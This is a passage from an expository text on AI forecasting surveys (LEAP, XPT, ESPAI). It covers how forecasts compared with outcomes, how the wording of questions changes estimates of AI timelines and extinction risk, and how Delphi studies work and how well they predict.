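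Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring about the first three waves, which asked about topics such as electricity use, investment and AI at work. It is less reassuring about later questions on catastrophe, because people with ties to effective altruism are more likely to answer those differently from others.

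The comparison groups at launch were 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group came from an opt-in panel and had already worked on demanding projects for the institute. The group is weighted to match the population on traits such as age, income and party, but its members are probably more patient with forecasting questions than most Americans. Members of the public are paid $8 a survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, although the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44.

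Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, which would put the first drop at 18% at most if the total of 339 is right. Either way, most of the losses came between the first two waves, which is common once participants learn how much work is involved.

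### What the panel forecast in 2026

Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. In the summer of 2025, panellists had estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants gave a second answer within one point of their first. Repeating the survey with new people could have found the same small rise, but would not have shown whether anybody had changed their mind.

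The same wave asked about AGI, which it defined as an affordable AI system that beats top professionals at nearly all economically useful tasks that aren't physical. The median expert date was 2050, but that was the date *if* AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. An even chance comes somewhat later, probably before 2065. The question will also resolve by a vote of the panel, so panellists had to predict their colleagues' future opinions as well as the technology. (Critics had objected to the reporting of an earlier question of this kind, and the institute revised its report and its launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.)

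Wave 9 followed in May and June and covered major risks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about a disaster of this size, so their doubts about AI risk are mostly about the most extreme outcomes.

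The forecasts were much lower for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, and they depended on how fast AI advances. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are far below those of Saeri and colleagues, who used a much broader definition of catastrophe.

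The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which included questions about benefits such as longer lives.

### Forecasts against outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the actual outcome. The first three rows are standard tests of language models.

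| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Yet across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. They predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' caution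 seems to have made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited the first rule, or slow trends that continued, which suited the second. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule.

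LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI. In Wave 4, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and each problem was worth almost seven points. This makes the exact score rather noisy, but it hardly explains an error of five years. In Wave 8, experts expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

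In Wave 2, in August and September 2025, panellists estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A computer check confirmed the proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes.

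The written reasons show where the forecasts went wrong. Many people who gave high probabilities cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. They were right about the problem, but a rival company solved it first. People who gave low probabilities argued that such problems need deep new ideas that current AI couldn't produce. Some also pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which is a doubt about the timing of the prize more than about AI's ability. The probabilities alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of doubt.

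A single outcome doesn't prove that a 10% forecast was unreasonable. But the errors on AI benchmarks and mathematics are mostly in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A group of forecasters who expected faster progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI examined 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of them had come through social media and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They also came close on several other tests but were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They expected leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Within the group, those who expected human-level machines soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

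### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

In the XPT, the most accurate forecasters didn't agree about the long run, so people can't simply adopt their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because 38 questions are too few to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones very well, especially when several of them depend on the same surprise about AI.

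Scoring the long-run forecasts wouldn't help much either. If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will get a Brier score of about 0.00001 and the experts' 3% a score of 0.0009. Forecasts of 50% and 50.1% for a coin toss would differ by about as much. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Researchers also know little about how to elicit such small probabilities, and asking for odds instead of percentages can change the answers enormously. Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

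A more promising argument is that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than experts did, so they may underestimate the danger too. LEAP's Wave 9 gives some support for this, because experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. By their estimates, each ten points of probability moved from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds about 0.8 points to the risk. That increase is far too small to close a gap like the one between 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration. Both sides there already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about what would happen next, and benchmark scores are weak evidence on that.

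The superforecasters' record on other subjects doesn't prove that they are right about AI either. Forecasters can score well on most short-run questions by assuming that little will change, as the success of the simple rules shows. Someone who made the same assumption about catastrophes would look accurate every year until one happened. The assumption may still be right, since most predicted catastrophes never happen, but a good score earned this way can't show whether AI is an exception.

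The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would be strong evidence that the superforecasters misjudged the speed of AI progress, but their estimate of extinction risk also depends on how dangerous they think AGI would be.

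## How the form of a forecasting question changes the answer

Similar people can give very different forecasts of the same event if researchers ask in different ways. ESPAI offers the best evidence because its organisers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the same questions. The XPT's public survey and LEAP each provide another example, though neither was a wording experiment.

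### Naming a year or giving a probability

ESPAI's best-known question asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. The survey defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible to serve on a jury, and consider what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

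In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents how likely such machines were within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version). They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version).

Both versions ask for three points on the same curve, which shows how the chance that the machines have arrived grows over time. To draw the rest of the curve, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a flexible mathematical form that suits waiting times. It gives the probability that the event has happened within $t$ years as

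$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

Suppose someone in the fixed-probabilities group answers 10, 25 and 50 years. A curve with $k$ = 3 and $\theta$ = 9.35 years passes within one percentage point of all three answers. In the fixed-years group, the same person should have said about 9% for 10 years, 36% for 20 and 80% for 40. The researchers fit one curve for each respondent, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

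In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group reached an even chance after 17 years (2040) and the fixed-years group after 34 years (2057). The dates would have been roughly the same if respondents had treated the two versions as equivalent. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. The 17-year gap between the versions is larger than the 13-year fall in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the fall attracted much more attention. The fall still seems to be real, because both surveys used both versions, and even the later of the two 2023 dates came before the 2022 combined date of 2060.

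Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. In 2016, Grace and colleagues estimated the effect on the logarithm of each respondent's even-chance date, measured in years from the survey. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities version was −0.34, which means that version shortened the wait by 29%, since $e^{-0.34}$ is about 0.71. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the comparison in 2019 with 289 researchers and got a coefficient of −0.570, or a 43% shorter wait. (They report 57%, apparently because they read the coefficient directly as a percentage, which only works for small values.) They warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. But the same effect appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it is probably not due to chance.

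Nobody has established why the versions produce different answers. Respondents may take a timescale from the fixed-years version, which lists dates up to 40 years away. Some may dislike giving high probabilities, which would keep their curves low and push the even-chance date further off. Others may think the machines will never be built. In the fixed-years version they can stop at 30% or 40%, while in the other they face pressure to name a year for 90%.

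Curve fitting could add to the gap. If someone answers 10%, 20% and 35% for 10, 20 and 40 years, the fitted gamma curve reaches 50% at about 65 years, although the survey asked about nothing beyond 40. The curve also rises to 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. When respondents to the 2023 survey wrote "never", the team recorded the answer as 100 million years.

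It isn't clear which version gives more accurate forecasts. The 2016 team found no clear guidance in earlier research, so they averaged the two. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared similar formats with 1,147 people, who forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, participants gave a value for each of five fixed percentages. In the other, they divided 100% among five fixed ranges of values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 when people supplied the values, but only 0.26 when they supplied the probabilities.

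Asking for values, which resembles ESPAI's fixed-probabilities version, therefore seems better at identifying people who forecast consistently well. It also confused some participants, who gave values that fell as the percentages rose. But Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats by different rules, so we can't tell from their experiment which produces more accurate forecasts.

ESPAI's narrower questions might eventually help show which version is more accurate, because respondents answered those in both versions too. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three years. When AI reaches milestones earlier than forecast, the version that produces earlier dates will look more accurate. That may only show that researchers underestimated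 AI in these years, and the other version could still do better on a slower technology.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI respondents also estimate when "full automation of labor" will be feasible. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation means this is true of every occupation. The question has the same instructions about jury service and feasibility as the one about tasks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues analysed 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, from random subsets of the respondents.

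| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, and the gap was even larger in the earlier surveys. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs.

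A difference in meaning could explain some of this. Doing a job also involves deciding which task comes next, combining the results and dealing with surprises, which respondents may not have counted as tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have imagined employers actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to consider feasibility.

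The explanation about physical work doesn't fit the respondents' examples very well. Before giving a date for full automation, they each named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare came third, and the skilled trades weren't in the top five.

Naming that occupation may have affected the answers. The occupation group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for the occupation they had named, and finally for full automation. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest cases, while respondents to the task question weren't asked to name the hardest task. If that explains the gap, the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

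The task question also included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which the occupation question lacked. Some respondents may have given later dates on the occupation question to allow for wars or other disasters. But this could explain most of the 69-year gap only if they thought such disruption was very likely.

In the 2016 survey, much of the conflict between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about jobs lies in the dates given for AI researchers. Grace and colleagues reported separate results for respondents who had studied in Europe, North America and Asia. The median forecasts for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons ranged from about 10 to 46 years. For AI researchers, they were 80 years in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, while the median for machines doing every task was 45 years across the whole survey. Full automation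 can't come before the last job is automatable, and its median was later than the one for AI researchers in Europe (131 years) and North America (169 years). In Asia it was 104 years, slightly earlier than for AI researchers alone. That inconsistency is smaller than the conflict with the forecasts about tasks, which respondents probably made without having research like their own in mind.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. This gives some support to the earlier date, but the forecast for every task also covers the hardest areas, which will take longer than the median one.

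The gap seems to come more from inconsistent answers than from a difference in what the questions mean. The definitions are almost identical, and they explicitly rule out the most obvious difference, between what machines can do and what employers adopt. A careful reader could justify a gap of some years, but 69 years is hard to defend. Anyone who reports only 2047 or only 2116 is in effect choosing one wording without telling the reader.

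Researchers gave these dates in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress. The 10% date for every task, 2027, has almost arrived. The closest figure from 2026 is the LEAP experts' median of 2050 for AGI, but it doesn't show that timelines have stayed the same since 2023. LEAP surveys a different group, its definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and its median is conditional on AGI arriving this century.

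### Percentages or odds

The effect is much larger for small probabilities. As part of the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

The institute then asked members of the same group again, using a different form of the question. Respondents first saw about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median chance of extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

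The same people answered both surveys, so the change in their answers can't come from a difference between two groups. But the second survey both replaced percentages with odds and added the examples, so the effects of those two changes can't be separated. People also had a second chance to think about the question, which may have changed their answers too.

One explanation is that people overstate small risks when asked for a percentage. The institute's Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at "not zero", perhaps 15%. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who means "very unlikely" may well choose a low whole number.

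The examples may instead have made the second set of answers too low. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples, and several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger said they may have judged probabilities badly, or may only have been trying to say the risk was very low. In the second case, the number depends more on the list than on any estimate of the risk.

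Neither median reliably shows what the public believes. Taken literally, an estimate of 1 in 15 million means that human extinction this century is less likely than a random baby becoming US president, and few respondents probably realized this. A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples, and would vary how rare the example events are.

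The experts' forecasts might fall in the same way. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for the XPT's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. A thousandfold drop would be much smaller than the public's, yet it would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI into about 1 in 260,000.

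Grace and colleagues acknowledge that ESPAI's figures on extinction might have a similar problem. They are somewhat reassured that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, but those researchers may have thought more about it because they were already worried.

Wording also affects experts' estimates of extinction in ESPAI, though by much less. In 2023, one random group of 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another 661 estimated the probability that this would happen through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the second question produced higher estimates, with a median of 10% and an average of 19.4%, compared with 5%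 and 16.2% for the first. The medians were the same in the 2022 survey. A specific route to disaster is probably easier to imagine, which makes it seem more likely.

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute hadn't yet tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters. It had started a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask about low probabilities. The experiment can use questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning, so the researchers can see which format produces the most accurate answers. With a few hundred participants, some formats already seemed to work better than others, though Karger didn't know whether this would last. Even if one format clearly did best, it might not be the best way to ask about human extinction, which has no statistical record like the one for lightning deaths.

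### Forecasting what a panel will say

In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP described three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

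LEAP asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. But the report presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of a world closest to the rapid scenario, although the question didn't ask how likely each scenario was.

The 23% could describe the chance of rapid progress, the chance that rapid progress gets the most votes, or the share of panellists who vote for it. The question asked for the third, but the report's main text used the first meaning and a footnote used the second. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the difference. titotal, another writer there, then explained it in detail and persuaded the institute to correct the report.

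A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 = 0.361$$

The expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, but should expect about 36% of the panel to vote for it. (The post by titotal gives 35%, from headcounts that don't quite match these percentages.)

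The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored this question by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Here that is 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 20% because the expert gives that outcome a 77% chance. An answer of 20% would be 70 points off if rapid progress happens, but its expected error is 16 points, compared with 25 for an answer of 36%. The same beliefs can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

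If an expert made the same assumptions about the panel and answered the literal question with 23%, their own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%, because (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.70 is 0.043. If they expected 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake instead of 20%, it would be about 16%. LEAP didn't ask experts for these assumptions, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from their answers.

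Many panellists probably didn't do any of this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what people had to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. Panellists who made the same mistake may have given their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report described their beliefs correctly by accident. The average mixes answers to different questions, and nobody knows how many panellists answered each one.

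The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came closest. That would make a direct forecast hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger also argued that this separates a forecaster's own views from those of the panel. A stubborn panellist who will call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict how everyone else will vote. In reply, titotal argued that one number can't separate the two. An answer of 50% could come from someone who expects a reliable panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

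Karger also said that the criticism did not much affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, and titotal accepted it. But the disputed question was one of only a few, out of 18, about AI progress in general, and the launch post cited it twice. The institute corrected the report and the post, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

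Bouchard had two other objections. The first was that the actual future might not closely resemble any of the scenarios, so the results should say which one "best matches" it. The institute quickly accepted this. The second was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including robots that load dishwashers in some homes, so it might have raised people's expectations. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%.

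That objection has since become weaker for intellectual work. In the slow scenario, people still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs, but AI agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. That result is weak evidence about household robots, and the scenarios may still have influenced the answers. To test whether they did, LEAP would have to show different sets of scenarios to randomly assigned groups.

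### Writing better forecasting questions

Wording experiments can measure many of these effects, and sometimes they detect none. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and one version of the question added research on bias to the list of examples. The difference between the groups was no larger than chance would explain, so the team could combine all 1,329 answers. When versions produce different answers, as they do for dates, a combined figure hides the difference unless the separate results appear beside it.

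Pilot interviews can catch misunderstandings before a survey goes out. The ESPAI team tested its new questions on AI researchers and students, but some confusion remained. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. The team also asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the researchers, data or computing improvements. So many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected they had misread the question. Interviews might also help to explain the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations, since an interviewer could ask the same researcher for both dates and why they differ.

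The questions that survey organisers most want to ask are often hard to score. ESPAI's questions about AI milestones asked when something would be "feasible". In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed them to ask when somebody would achieve it and make it public. This made the outcomes easier to check, but a later date in the new survey could simply reflect the delay between being able to do something and doing it.

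For LEAP, titotal suggests asking both kinds of question. Panellists would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then estimate the chance that each gets the most votes, and the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" under each scenario. The institute could score the predictions about the panel, still learn what people believe, and check the answers for consistency. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should predict that 36% of the panel will choose it. If they predict 23%, they have probably misread the question.

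## How a Delphi study works, and whether it improves judgement

In most of the surveys described so far, people answered alone and the organisers combined the answers. Experts in a Delphi study can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's, and their final answers are usually closer together than their first ones. It is much harder to tell whether they are also more accurate.

### Origins at RAND

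RAND, a research organisation founded to advise the US Air Force, developed the method early in the Cold War. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described an experiment meant to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The experiment showed that experts' answers can converge, but not that they converge on the right answer, because the estimate has never been tested.

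Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) lists four defining features of the Delphi method. Panellists are anonymous, so they can judge an idea without knowing who proposed it and change their minds without losing face. They answer in several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers control what feedback panellists see, which usually includes the group's average. The result is a statistical summary of the last round, such as the median, rather than a text negotiated by a committee.

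### A study step by step

Organisers begin by choosing a panel. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts with varied knowledge, though there is little evidence on panel size. Two experiments compared groups of different sizes, from three to 11 people, and found no clear differences in accuracy. Expertise seems to matter more. In one study, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field, and less accurate on other questions. As with other hand-picked panels, the results don't represent experts in general.

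In an early large Delphi study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) set up six panels to forecast developments up to fifty years ahead, on subjects including automation, space and the prevention of war. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

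In the first, open-ended round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions and breakthroughs that the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years, then condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, panellists estimated how likely each item was to happen in each of several periods. The researchers used these estimates to work out the year by which each panellist saw an even chance. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of these years was 1975. A quarter of the answers fell before 1972 and a quarter after 1988, so the middle half covered 16 years. Delphi studies often use this distance, called the quartile range, to measure disagreement.

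In the third round, Gordon and Helmer gave the panel feedback and let members revise their answers. They told the panel that it broadly agreed on ten items and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to object. For 17 other items, they sent a summary of the answers so far and asked people who had given unusually early or late dates to explain why. The fourth round repeated the process. Across the four panels that answered the same questions more than once, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first.

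Some of that narrowing may have come from clearer questions. In the third round, the automation panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and do well on them. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, and in the fourth round the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. The estimates were closer together but wrong, since three-quarters of the panellists saw an even chance of such a machine by 2000 and none existed by then.

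### When to stop

The organisers also need a rule for ending the study. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes three: stop when the answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a set number of rounds.

Agreement means that the answers are close together, while stability means that they have stopped changing between rounds. Suppose ten experts estimate when a technology will arrive. If five say 2035, five say 2080, and all of them repeat their answers in the next round, the panel is stable but doesn't agree. If all ten say 2040 in one round and 2055 in the next, they agree both times but aren't stable, and a study that stopped as soon as they agreed would report 2040 and miss the change.

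Rowe and Wright recommend holding rounds until the answers are stable, and think three rounds of set questions are generally enough. They consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. In the XPT, months of discussion hardly moved either side, which suggests that such disagreements can last. In the 1964 study, the science panel never agreed on when people would be able to raise their intelligence by connecting their brains to computers. The median answer was 2020, but the quartile range ran from 1990 to "never".

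Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, built a check for stability into a Delphi study on how health researchers should report consensus studies. At least 80% of respondents had to support a proposed item after at least two rounds of voting. If an item passed in the first round and failed in the second, the team called the agreement "unstable", revised the item and put it to a third vote.

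### Variants

A classical Delphi study starts with an open question, as the 1964 study did. Many later studies start with a ready-made list, which saves time. Health researchers, the method's biggest users since the 1980s, have also added meetings and often call the result a "modified Delphi".

The computer scientist Murray Turoff introduced the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions about what governments or organisations should do. It is meant to map disagreements and options, so a split panel is a useful result. Panellists may rate a proposal's desirability and feasibility separately, and add arguments for and against it. Separate ratings distinguish a proposal that half the panel opposes from one that everyone likes but half the panel thinks is politically impossible, whereas a single rating of support could make the two look the same.

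In a real-time Delphi, panellists log in to a website whenever they like during a set period, instead of answering in rounds. After answering a question, they immediately see the group's current median, its quartile range and other people's reasons, and they can revise their answers as often as they want. Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote the 1964 study, and Adam Pease described this form in 2006, after an American defence agency had funded work on collecting judgements faster. Comparisons have found that its results are similar to those of ordinary rounds. However, panellists see different information depending on when they log in, and the first see a summary of only a few answers.

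### Evidence on accuracy

Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews the experiments and counts how often Delphi groups gave more accurate or better judgements than the alternatives.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of people's separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

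The score of 12 to two is weaker evidence for Delphi than it looks. According to Rowe and Wright, only five of the 12 studies reported significant improvements, and two of those may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by an amount that could be due to chance. The last two found that Delphi did better only in some conditions. In one of them, panels improved at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

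The comparison with ordinary discussions rests on even less evidence. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would still win at least five of six comparisons that had a winner about 11% of the time by chance. Another study, not included in the table, found Delphi more accurate on almanac-style factual questions but less accurate on forecasts.

The discussion groups in such experiments may also have been unusually weak. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined an experiment from 1966 in which Delphi groups beat face-to-face groups at forecasting 16 economic indicators. The face-to-face groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator. Real committees usually have a chair, and their members often know whose judgement to trust on which subject.

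The Delphi groups may also have been weak. Most experiments used students, asked them questions that meant little to them, and gave them only averages as feedback, which Rowe and Wright consider a poor test of the method. A panel of experts who exchange reasons might do better, but there are too few good experiments to say by how much. The 1999 review also found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods, such as having people estimate alone, talk, and estimate again.

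In studies where a control group answered the same questions again without any feedback, the control group did as well as the Delphi group or better. Some of the benefit of a Delphi study may therefore come from thinking about a question twice, which doesn't require a panel. However, the feedback in these studies was mostly average answers, without the reasons behind them.

### Who changes their mind, and why

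Convergence alone doesn't make the average more accurate. Suppose each panellist starts with an answer $x_i$, the group's mean is $m$, and everyone moves the same fraction $a$ of the way towards the mean. Each new answer is

$$x_i' = x_i + a(m-x_i)$$

If everyone moves halfway towards the group's mean, the spread of answers halves. The mean stays the same because the distances above and below it cancel out, so the error in the group's average doesn't change.

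The average improves only if the people who are wrong move more than the people who are right. Say the true answer is 105 and five people guess 100, 110, 160, 200 and 230, giving a mean of 160. If only the two highest move halfway to the mean, the new mean is 149. If only the two lowest do, it rises to 171. The guesses are closer together in both cases, but in the second the average is less accurate than before.

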